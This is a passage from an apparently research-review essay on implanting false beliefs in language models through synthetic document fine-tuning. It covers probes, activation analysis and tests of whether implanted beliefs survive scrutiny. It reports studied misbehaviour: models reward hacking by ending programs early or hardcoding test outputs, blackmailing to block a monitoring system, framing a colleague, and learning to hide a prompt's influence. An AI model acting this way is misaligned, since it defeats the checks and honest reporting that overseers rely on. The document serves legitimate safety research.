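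This account doesn't cover claims about events after the model's training cutoff. The model never had an original answer about those events, so it can't be returning to one if it gives up the claim. The reverse search experiment is also hard to reconcile with the account, because a stored answer seemed to give the truth little advantage.

The existence of a stored answer also doesn't explain why the invented Kansas result survived a critique in which the prompted model recalled the real one. To explain why Kansas differed from gravity, the account has to add that pretraining fixed the gravity answer more firmly, and so it relies on the prior from the first explanation.

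The account is also hard to refute as it stands, because whenever a model reverts, one can say afterwards that the question must have reached the original answer. To test it, researchers would have to measure k(q) before SDF, for instance by recording how consistently the model uses the inverse square law when answering each of several hundred questions about gravity. If the account is right, the fine-tuned model should revert on the questions where the original model used the law most consistently.

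## What the model's internal activations show

Every test so far has relied on the model's answers. But a model could recommend 450°F while still representing that figure as false, in which case the right question might elicit the original answer. Slocum and colleagues therefore also examined the model's activations. They reasoned that a model trained only to act as if a claim were true would probably represent it differently from facts it has learned. Sutradhar and Roger had another reason to examine activations, because their reinforcement learning had made one model's answers poor evidence of what it believed.

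Activations alone can't establish whether a model believes an implanted claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether SDF has worked is essentially the same problem as finding out what an ordinary model believes. Researchers have to calibrate their method on statements they assume the model accepts or rejects, and hope it also works on the implanted claim.

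### The standard truth probe

Slocum and colleagues built their truth probe in five steps:

1. They took descriptions of real things from DBpedia14, a dataset that assigns each one to one of 14 categories. One entry describes a Colombian airline, which belongs under "company".
2. They put each description into a question that offered two categories, and added an answer. The correct category made a true statement and the wrong one a false statement, for 200 statements in all.
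3. They ran Llama 3.3 70B on each statement and recorded the activations at the last token, in layer 35 of 80.
4. They fitted a logistic regression to these activations.
5. They checked that the result also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements.

The fitted probe computes

P(true | a) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of 8,192 activations, w and b come from the fitting, and σ is the same function as in the earlier probe. The fifth step matters because a linear classifier with 8,192 inputs can fit almost any labelling of 200 statements, even a random one.

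To test an implanted claim, the researchers reused the 40 two-option questions from their multiple-choice test. They turned each question into two statements, one ending in the letter of the original answer and the other in the letter of the implanted answer. They counted a question as showing belief in the implanted claim only if the probe classified the implanted statement as true and the original one as false. A probe that classified each statement at random would meet this condition a quarter of the time, and one that classified every statement as true would never meet it. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model still represents the original answer as true.

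After SDF, most claims scored high, and the main exceptions were the most egregious ones. For the typical claim, the probe now classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false.

Prompting had much the same effect, although prompted models often drop a claim once someone challenges it. A high score on this probe therefore doesn't guarantee that a belief will survive questioning. When Slocum and colleagues placed the warning prompt before the same statements, the scores fell more for the prompted model than for the SDF model, which matched the pattern in the models' answers. The probe seems to measure how the model treats a statement in its current context, so it can't rule out that another context would restore the original answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises the same concern about SDF beliefs in general, and suggests that how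 much a belief depends on context has more to do with its content than with how the model acquired it.

The probe may also be less independent of the behavioural tests than it seems. In both the training and test statements, the last token ends an answer to a two-way choice, so the probe could have learned to detect whether the model itself would have given that answer. If so, it largely repeats the multiple-choice test. Statements in another format would help to check this. Slocum and colleagues tried the probe on 80 short chats per claim, half giving the true answer in a full sentence and half the false one. SDF and prompted models scored only moderately on these, but unaltered Llama scored high, which suggests that the probe works less well on chats.

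### A probe trained on the implanted falsehoods

The standard probe learns only from ordinary facts, so it can't detect a signal specific to implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues built a stricter, *adversarial* probe to look for one. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, using 40,000 documents for each, and also included 20 topics they had not trained the model on. To save compute, they used the smaller model and left out the usual web pages.

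They then trained a linear probe on layer 15 activations from 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The labels always followed the real facts. If the model had fully accepted the implanted claims, a probe that detected only what the model accepts would do badly on a third of the topics:

| Topics | Statement the model accepts | Statement labelled true | Would "what the model accepts" give the right label? |
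|---|---|---|---|
| 20 untouched | The true one | The true one | Yes |
| 20 with an implanted true claim | The true one | The true one | Yes |
| 20 with an implanted false claim | The false one | The true one | No |

To do well on all 60, the probe needs some further feature that marks the implanted falsehoods. The probe is tested on a topic left out of its training, so this feature must be common to many of the falsehoods rather than particular to cakes or Kansas.

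Such a feature evidently exists, because the probe identified most of the false claims, though it missed all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff ones.

The after-cutoff result is weaker evidence of deep belief than it seems. The model had never learned about those events, so there was no suppressed knowledge for the probe to detect. The results for the three before-cutoff claims are stronger evidence, since the model's original training data probably included true reports that contradicted them.

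Slocum and colleagues conclude that the claims the probe missed are *linearly indiscriminable* from genuine knowledge, meaning that no direction in activation space separates the two. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because leaving one topic out of the probe's training tests only for a signal that a claim shares with the other implanted falsehoods. The probe would miss a signal specific to that claim. A nonlinear classifier might also detect the claims this probe missed.

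### Distinguishable without being disbelieved

In their summary of the work, Slocum and colleagues treat an accurate probe as a sign that the model "knows" which claims are false. In the paper, they are more cautious and warn that a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. This caution seems right, because the researchers gave the probe the correct labels for 59 topics, which the model does not have. The activations could contain a direction that separates the false claims from the true ones without that direction affecting any answer.

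The direction might also reflect how the model learned the claims. All the implanted claims come from machine-written text that the model read late in its training, and either property could affect its activations. The 20 implanted true claims control for this. The statement that resembles the synthetic documents is false in topics with an implanted false claim and true in topics with an implanted true claim. Resemblance to the documents therefore gives the wrong label as often as the right one, so the probe can't use it to tell true statements from false ones.

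Slocum and colleagues also trained a version of the probe without the implanted true claims, so that every claim resembling the documents was false. This probe identified the before-cutoff claims more easily, though two of them still largely passed as true, as did all the after-cutoff claims. The improvement shows that SDF leaves traces unrelated to truth, but there are only five before-cutoff claims, so it may amount to little more than one claim.

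Such traces also appear when the model reads text unrelated to the claim. The researchers ran a small Qwen model on 2,000 ordinary web texts before and after SDF, this time without the masked tag, and averaged the difference in activations at layer 15. When they translated this average into words, many of the top 20 concerned the implanted claim. When they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which covers five of the same claims, reports that using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduces this bias, but also affects how far the model sides with the claim. Traces of cake documents in a model reading about something else show that it differs from its original version, but not that it doubts the claim.

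### What the adversarial probe responds to

To find out what the adversarial probe had picked up, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Most features are inactive on any given text, and people can often work out what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it most. The researchers trained a probe on all 60 topics, took its direction w, and computed w · dᵢ for every feature. A positive score means that the feature pushes the probe towards "true", and a negative one that it pushes towards "false". They read through the 20 features with the largest scores and published examples for six:

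| What activates the feature | Score |
|---|---|
| False statements about geography and history, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada | −0.36 |
| Being statistically normal, or in the majority | +0.34 |
| Labels in classification tasks, especially "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
| Traditional or cautious choices | +0.31 |
| Conspiracy theories and unproven ideas | −0.29 |
| Impossible "what if" scenarios, such as lifting an elephant with a helium balloon | −0.26 |

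The feature for false statements would probably appear even if the model believed every implanted claim, so it is not good evidence of disbelief. Slocum and colleagues point out that truth probes generally have such a feature. This probe needed one to correctly label the 40 of 60 topics that contained no implanted falsehood.

The feature for hypotheticals suggests that the model may represent implanted claims a little like hypothetical scenarios. If so, asking the model what is actually true might separate the two. However, this feature has the smallest score of the six, and its examples are mostly physics puzzles, so it could simply respond to claims that break physical laws.

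The two features for ordinariness may simply reflect how often the synthetic documents present their claims as surprising, which Slocum and colleagues suspect the probe exploits. The implanted true claims would not fully control for this if Claude described the false claims as surprising more often than the true ones. The published word counts don't show whether it did, because they leave out the documents about true claims. Counting the words in those documents too would be a simple check.

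The scores also can't show how much each feature helps identify implanted falsehoods in particular. Researchers could remove one feature at a time from w and see which claims the probe then misses. If the probe still caught the subtle claims without the two features for ordinariness, the style of the documents would be a less likely explanation.

Slocum and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable model that knew about SDF could notice these traces and infer that the associated claims were false. The traces could therefore lead a model to disbelieve the claims later, even if they have nothing to do with disbelief now.

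### Counting words for falsity

Sutradhar and Roger took a different approach, which needs no labelled examples of true and false statements. They used the *Jacobian lens*, a tool from Anthropic that translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they are pushing the model towards. For each layer l, it fits a matrix Jₗ that approximates how a change in that layer's activations hₗ affects the final layer. The decoded scores for every word in the vocabulary are then

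scores = U · norm(Jₗ hₗ)

where norm is the model's own final rescaling step and U is the matrix that it normally uses to turn final activations into words. They fitted the lens on unaltered Qwen3-8B with 24 short, general texts.

To measure falsity, the researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words at each position and layer were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The list includes Chinese terms because Qwen's activations often decode into Chinese. They averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28, so the score can run from 0 to 10. The figures below come from the point where the model has just finished reading a claim in its prompt.

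| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity score |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Unaltered Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| SDF model | The false claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF model | False claims implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Model trained to accept any claim in its tag | False | 0.013 |
| Model trained to accept any claim in its tag | True | 0.010 |

An SDF model thus registers false claims as false unless it was trained on them. Words for falsity still appear when it reads other false claims, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning merely breaks the lens.

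But it does so less than unaltered Qwen. If the two sets of claims are comparable, the score fell by about 40%, which suggests that SDF also weakens the model's reaction to falsehoods in general. A separate test also suggests this. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The SDF models gave "real" an average probability of 0.343, compared with 0.008 for unaltered Qwen.

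The researchers also took readings while the models wrote their answers, with broadly similar results. These readings are harder to interpret because unaltered Qwen would not normally write an answer that assumes a false claim. The researchers instead gave it an answer written by another model, so its readings may partly reflect wording it would not have produced itself.

The training could produce the near-zero score for a model's own claim without removing the original answer. The last step in writing the documents was to strip out hedging and any allusion to the true account. A model trained on 10,000 such texts learns that words like "false" and "mistaken" rarely follow this claim, and those are the words counted with the lens. The model might still recall the truth when asked a different question. A more direct test would count the words of the original answer. If "350" ranked high in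 the middle layers while the model was writing "450°F", the original answer would still be active, even if words like "false" ranked low.

### Whether internal readings predict reversion

The internal tests and the behavioural ones rank the classes of claim similarly at the two extremes, but differ in between.

| How the model got the claim | Under warning, critique and debate | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
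|---|---|---|---|
| SDF, egregious | Often gives way, especially under critique | Mostly accepts it, except for the most egregious | Identifies it as false |
| SDF, subtle | Mostly holds | Accepts it | Identifies it as false |
| SDF, before-cutoff | Mostly holds | Accepts it | Misses three of five |
| SDF, after-cutoff | Mostly holds | Accepts it | Misses all |
| System prompt | Often gives way | Accepts most | Identifies most as false |

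The standard probe would wrongly predict that claims from a system prompt hold up, and the adversarial probe would wrongly predict that subtle claims give way. The second mismatch is less certain because the adversarial probe was run on a much smaller model with 40 claims implanted at once, while the behavioural results come from Llama 70B with one claim at a time. Subtle claims might be more fragile in the smaller model's behaviour too.

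Agreement between classes would be weak evidence anyway, because a claim's plausibility before training predicts much of how it fares under questioning and could separately affect the activations. A probe is useful for predicting reversion only if it can identify which of two equally plausible claims will give way.

No study appears to have shown that a probe can do this for claims implanted by SDF. Slocum and colleagues plot the standard probe's results claim by claim, but don't compare them with what each claim did under critique or in debate. Sutradhar and Roger come closest. For 80 false claims, they compared the falsity score, measured while the model was answering, with how often the model held the claim through two rounds of push-back. They did this only for models that read the claim in a tag:

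| Model | Rank correlation between falsity score and holding the claim | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to accept any claim in its tag | +0.03 | −0.20 to +0.26 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | −0.37 | −0.53 to −0.16 |

In the model without reinforcement learning, the falsity score did not predict whether the model would hold a claim. After reinforcement learning, the score was somewhat predictive. When a claim the model never held was compared with one it held at least once, the never-held claim had the higher score 79% of the time.

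Even this doesn't show that the score predicts reversion. The held rate also depends on the model's first reply, so the score may be identifying claims the model never accepted rather than claims it accepted and then dropped. To separate the two, researchers would have to take the reading before any challenge and include only claims the model had asserted. They would also need many more SDF models than Sutradhar and Roger's 25, because with 25 claims, an observed correlation of −0.37 would be compatible with true values from about −0.67 to just above zero.

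## Whether withstanding scrutiny shows belief

Slocum and colleagues call an implanted claim a belief when the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and has activations for it that resemble those for true statements. They define *belief depth* as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves, in these respects, like one the model learned in pretraining. The definition leaves open whether a model has anything like a human belief. It draws partly on philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a belief if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it does.

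A test result supports belief only if a model without the belief would probably have done worse:

strength of evidence = P(passes | believes) / P(passes | does not believe)

The prompted model gives a rough estimate of the lower term, assuming that a system prompt doesn't change what a model believes. This model also used the false claims in related tasks, and the standard truth probe classified most of them as true, so these two results do little to distinguish belief from going along with a prompt. The prompted model did worse than SDF models under critique and in debate, so much of the case for belief depends on how SDF models respond to scrutiny.

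### Using the claim in other tasks

Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of questions and tasks to test how far a claim spreads. First, they gave the cake model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a recipe. Second, they asked about consequences of the claim without mentioning it, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens. Third, they asked for rough estimates that depend on the claim indirectly. For example, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

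SDF models generally used the implanted claim in all three settings, but less often for egregious claims in the practical tasks. The model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The practical tasks look very different from the training documents, so the models had learned more than how to continue an article about the claim.

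*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, found much less spread. Training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of their answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks. Training on liberal and conservative conversations had a weaker effect on questions further from the training topics, but it still changed results on a downstream task that measured gender bias.

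The two studies may not conflict. Software for an oven needs a temperature, so the model has to choose one, and SDF has taught it 450°F. But a model could believe that factory farms are cruel and still write the chicken recipe a user requested, because acting on the belief would also require a reason to override the request. Training on conversations may supply such reasons more readily, since it shapes the assistant's own replies, including what it approves of. So the ICML result is better evidence that facts learned from documents don't readily become motives than that the model doesn't believe those facts.

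### Pretence and belief-like tendencies

A model can pass many belief tests by pretending to hold the belief, as unaltered Llama did when Slocum and colleagues told it to pretend. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) might work similarly if thousands of documents acted as an unstated instruction to pretend. But when acting on a plausible claim would cause harm, the SDF model kept to the claim more often than the pretending model did, which is evidence against this explanation.

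A model can still pass the harm test while only pretending to believe a claim, since people have long used fictional framings to get harmful answers from chat models. Failing the test is also ambiguous, because a model may drop a harmful claim that training implanted only weakly.

One reply is that nobody tells an SDF model to pretend during the tests. A model's answer to a plain question is normally good evidence of what it believes, even though a special instruction can produce a false positive. This is a fair defence of the tests for ordinary models, but a weaker one for models whose developers are trying to make them pass, since a training method might succeed by teaching the model to pretend.

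The word "belief" may also suggest more unity than a language model has. A model can tend to state a claim, calculate with it, defend it and act on it. These tendencies usually occur together in people, but the gravity model used the inverse cube law in exercises and rejected it in a critique. If a model's beliefs consist only of such tendencies, there may be no further fact about whether it "really" accepts the law.

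Researchers can still ask whether a model has the tendency they need. A developer who replaces dangerous knowledge with a false version needs the model to keep to that version when a determined user objects. A researcher who stages a fake opportunity for misbehaviour needs the model to act as if the opportunity were real. Someone who wants to shape the effects of later training needs the implanted claim to influence what the model learns next. Arguing with the model or giving it a practical task doesn't test for that influence.

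### A belief that did not guide later training

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief could influence later training. The tests involved *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can develop *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated settings. For example, a model that has learned to cheat on programming tests may cooperate with malicious users or undermine human oversight.

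Developers can reduce this effect with *inoculation prompting*, which adds a prompt during training that describes reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learns to cheat but misbehaves much less elsewhere. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether SDF could inoculate a model in advance, by teaching it that reward hacking is compatible with aligned behaviour (roughly, what its developers want).

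They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents totaling some 200 million tokens, about ten times as many tokens as Slocum and colleagues used for one claim. The documents describe a world in which developers welcome reward hacking because it exposes flaws they can fix. One is a magazine essay dated 2035 about a fictional "Cooperative Debugging Paradigm", which includes an invented evaluation that found 61% fewer safety incidents.

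The model then took 11 belief tests, most adapted from Slocum and colleagues. They included direct questions, context comparison, practical tasks, the warning prompt, critique and debate. In two further tests, the model judged examples of its own reward hacking. In every setting, it expressed the implanted belief significantly more often than unaltered Llama. This is a clear change, but exceeding unaltered Llama's rate is an easier standard than holding the belief nearly all the time.

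Jose and Stastny then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a correct solution would fail. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. After this training, they measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from simulated conversations run by an automated auditor. The other two were how often the model tried to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system, including by blackmail, and how often it framed a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

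SDF raised the monitoring score from about 0 to about 0.9 before any reinforcement learning, and the researchers are not sure why. The figures below exclude that score.

| Starting model | Misalignment before reinforcement learning | After learning to reward hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama after SDF | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The model that had learned to approve of reward hacking became *more* misaligned when it learned to hack. When the SDF model was trained on a version of the problems without the flaws, its misalignment reached only 0.334, so most of the increase came from learning to cheat. The SDF models learned to cheat sooner, but all the cheating runs ended with a hack rate near 100%, so a difference in the amount of cheating is unlikely to explain the result.

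With all ten scores included, the four SDF runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without SDF between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual division produces a gap this large, so p = 1/126 ≈ 0.008. However, the runs within each group differ only in their reinforcement learning, and another round of SDF might have produced a model that responded differently.

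Inoculation prompts kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to cheat, while a belief implanted by SDF did not prevent misalignment even though it had survived debate. When challenged, however, models usually drop a claim in a prompt more easily than one implanted by SDF. Resistance to argument and influence on later learning are therefore separate properties. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because one of the prompts also told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests, which goes beyond stating a belief.

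### Why the belief did not protect the model

Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF adds new associations more easily than it removes old ones. Pretraining presumably linked reward hacking with misbehaviour in general, and the documents gave the model a favourable view of reward hacking without breaking that link. The documents may even have strengthened it.

To test this explanation, the researchers wrote about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. Unaltered Llama showed no sign of this link, since learning to reward hack barely changed how often it gave consequentialist reasons. The model gave such reasons much more often after SDF on these documents and the same reinforcement learning, but not after either alone. SDF can therefore affect what a model learns later, at least when it doesn't have to overcome an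 existing association. The two experiments also differ in subject and number of documents, so they don't establish that the existing association caused the different results.

The content of the documents offers another explanation. The magazine essay praises systems that find loopholes and report them, but in the programming tasks the model exploited loopholes without reporting them. A model that fully believed the essay might still disapprove of unreported cheating. However, the SDF model judged its own cheating more favourably than unaltered Llama did, which counts against this explanation. Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific cheats might have worked better.

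It is also possible that emergent misalignment doesn't depend on what the model believes about cheating. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever internal features make cheating more likely. If some of those features also produce other bad behaviour, that behaviour will increase too, whatever answers the model gives about the ethics of reward hacking. In that case, the failed inoculation would show that the belief had little influence on the weight updates, and the model might still hold it in every other sense. The implanted claim is also partly a value judgement, so the result may not carry over to factual claims, such as those about an oven temperature or a referendum.

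Nutter and colleagues found a related weakness in 120-billion-parameter Nemotron models that other researchers had trained on documents about good conduct. Before the models learned to follow instructions, those researchers had measured a blackmail rate of 0% in a staged scenario, compared with 19% for a control model. After instruction training, Nutter and colleagues measured 31.5% for the document-trained model and 37% for the control. The documents taught values rather than false facts, but later training seems to have removed most of the documents' effect without anyone arguing against those values.

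### Resistance from damaged judgement

An SDF model might miss an error because training has made it worse at recognising falsehoods in general. Its failure to catch the error in a critique would then be weak evidence of how firmly it held the implanted claim.

Nutter and colleagues' probes showed such a loss, which they named *reality drift*, and the models' answers showed it too. The researchers asked whether various things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

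p(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

separation = average p(real) for real things − average p(real) for invented things

A model that distinguishes them perfectly has a separation of 1. The invented things, such as a drug named tavoxidine and a company named Orrenhaus Labs, did not come from the model's own training documents. Sutradhar and Roger later used the same test with their own list, and the last row below shows their results.

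| Model | Subject of the documents | Separation before SDF | After SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | A hidden behaviour, such as promoting animal welfare | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | A hidden behaviour | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | One false claim | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | One false claim | 0.94 | 0.62 |

The documents about hidden behaviours most reduced the separation between real and fictional things. After training on them, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Training on single false claims also reduced the separation, but in Sutradhar and Roger's models the reduction was mostly for unfamiliar names. The separation between real things and famous fiction fell only from 0.99 to 0.93, and the models were still as confident as before that real things were real.

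A model that readily accepts unfamiliar names may fail to object to an invented study or official in a text it is criticising, which could make some implanted claims look more robust than they are. But general credulity doesn't explain why a model gives the wrong result for a Kansas vote that it learned about in pretraining. And if synthetic document fine-tuning had destroyed the ability to recognise falsehoods, egregious claims should also have survived critique, but many did not.

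Slocum and colleagues' main models probably drifted less, because their training put a masked tag before each document. When Nutter and colleagues added such a tag to the training on hidden behaviours, Qwen3-14B's average p(real) for invented things fell from 0.59 to 0.28, a large improvement but still well above the unmodified model's figure of about 0.06.

SDF can also damage a model's reasoning. After SDF on single false claims, Nutter and colleagues' Qwen3-14B answered 30% of a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions correctly, down from 62%. Guessing would give 25%. A model this impaired would be a poor critic of almost any technical text. Sutradhar and Roger found no measurable loss on three ability tests, including the same science questions, so the damage seems to depend on the training recipe.

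A simple control would be to ask the SDF model to criticise texts containing false claims it wasn't trained on. If the cake model catches an error about Roman concrete but misses the oven temperature, general damage to its ability to find errors probably doesn't explain the miss. If it misses both, its failure on the cake text is weak evidence of belief.

### Implanting a claim with less damage

Nutter and colleagues' remedy, *grafting*, separates SDF from the training that turned the model into a chat assistant. They run SDF on the earlier, pretrained version of the model and add the resulting change in weights to the chat version:

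grafted model = θ_chat + Δ

where θ_chat stands for the chat model's weights and Δ for the change that SDF produced in the pretrained model. Because SDF never adjusts the chat model directly, it should interfere less with what that model learned in chat training.

They tested this with five false claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For a fair comparison, they also used versions of the ordinary SDF models from the point in training where belief on open-ended questions first reached the grafted models' level.

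| Version of Qwen3-14B | Belief rate | p(real) for invented things | Science questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 10% | 0.06 | 62% |
| Ordinary SDF, earlier checkpoint | 84% | 0.21 | 37% |
| Grafted | 82% | 0.09 | 58% |

The grafted models had nearly the same rate of belief, but their judgement about what is real was much better and they lost little of their ability in science. A model can therefore score high on belief questions without its judgement being badly damaged.

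The belief rate is weaker evidence about resistance to scrutiny, because it averages over 50 questions, of which only ten put the model under pressure over several turns. The grafted models scored 82% overall and 89% on the 20 open-ended questions. If they scored 100% on the 20 multiple-choice and word-association questions, they held the claim on about 30% of the pressure questions. Lower scores on those 20 would allow a higher figure, up to 100%. The results are thus compatible with either fragile or very firm beliefs. Running the critique and debate tests on grafted models would show whether implanted claims still hold up when the model's judgement is largely intact.

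### Rewarding a model for passing the test

A measure of belief becomes less useful once a model is trained to score well on it, as Sutradhar and Roger's reinforcement learning experiment shows. They rewarded the model for acting on a fact in its prompt without naming the source, and this reward was nearly the same as their measure of belief.

The model could earn the reward by coming to treat the fact as its own knowledge, or by learning to follow the prompt without mentioning it. The reward is the same either way, and the second may be easier to learn.

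An invented example shows the effect on the test. Suppose half of a group of models believe a claim, and 95% of the believers pass the test but only 10% of the others do. Then

P(believes | passes) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90

If training teaches the non-believers to hide the source, so that 90% of them pass, the same calculation gives about 0.51. Passing the test is now almost no evidence of belief, although more models pass than before.

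Several of Sutradhar and Roger's unsuccessful runs produced high scores in unintended ways. When the reward gave partial credit for indirect references to the prompt, the share of replies that sided with the fact reached 0.95, but 78% to 93% of those that answered direct questions still cited the prompt. In another run, with a higher learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning, which left it hardly any opportunity to reveal where the fact came from.

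Mentioning the prompt can be the main sign that a model is only following it. When the researchers trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, to accept facts in its prompt, it sided with the false facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its replies did so without citing the prompt. Rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt would remove this sign, whether or not it changed what the model believed.

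Sutradhar and Roger measured their main results on kinds of questions that the reward had not covered. This guards against a model that has only learned to handle particular wordings, but not against one that has learned a general habit of hiding the source. The reward did not directly influence their internal measure of falsity, but that measure was already close to zero before reinforcement learning. It had almost no room to fall further, so it could provide little evidence about whether the later rise in belief scores reflected a real change.

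Researchers apply a weaker form of the same pressure when they choose a training recipe by its belief scores. Slocum and colleagues tried several versions of each method and kept the one that performed best. This favours versions that pass the tests, whatever the reason they pass, so tests that played no part in the choice are more informative. Jose and Stastny's experiment is valuable partly because Slocum and colleagues had not tuned SDF to control what a model learns from later training.
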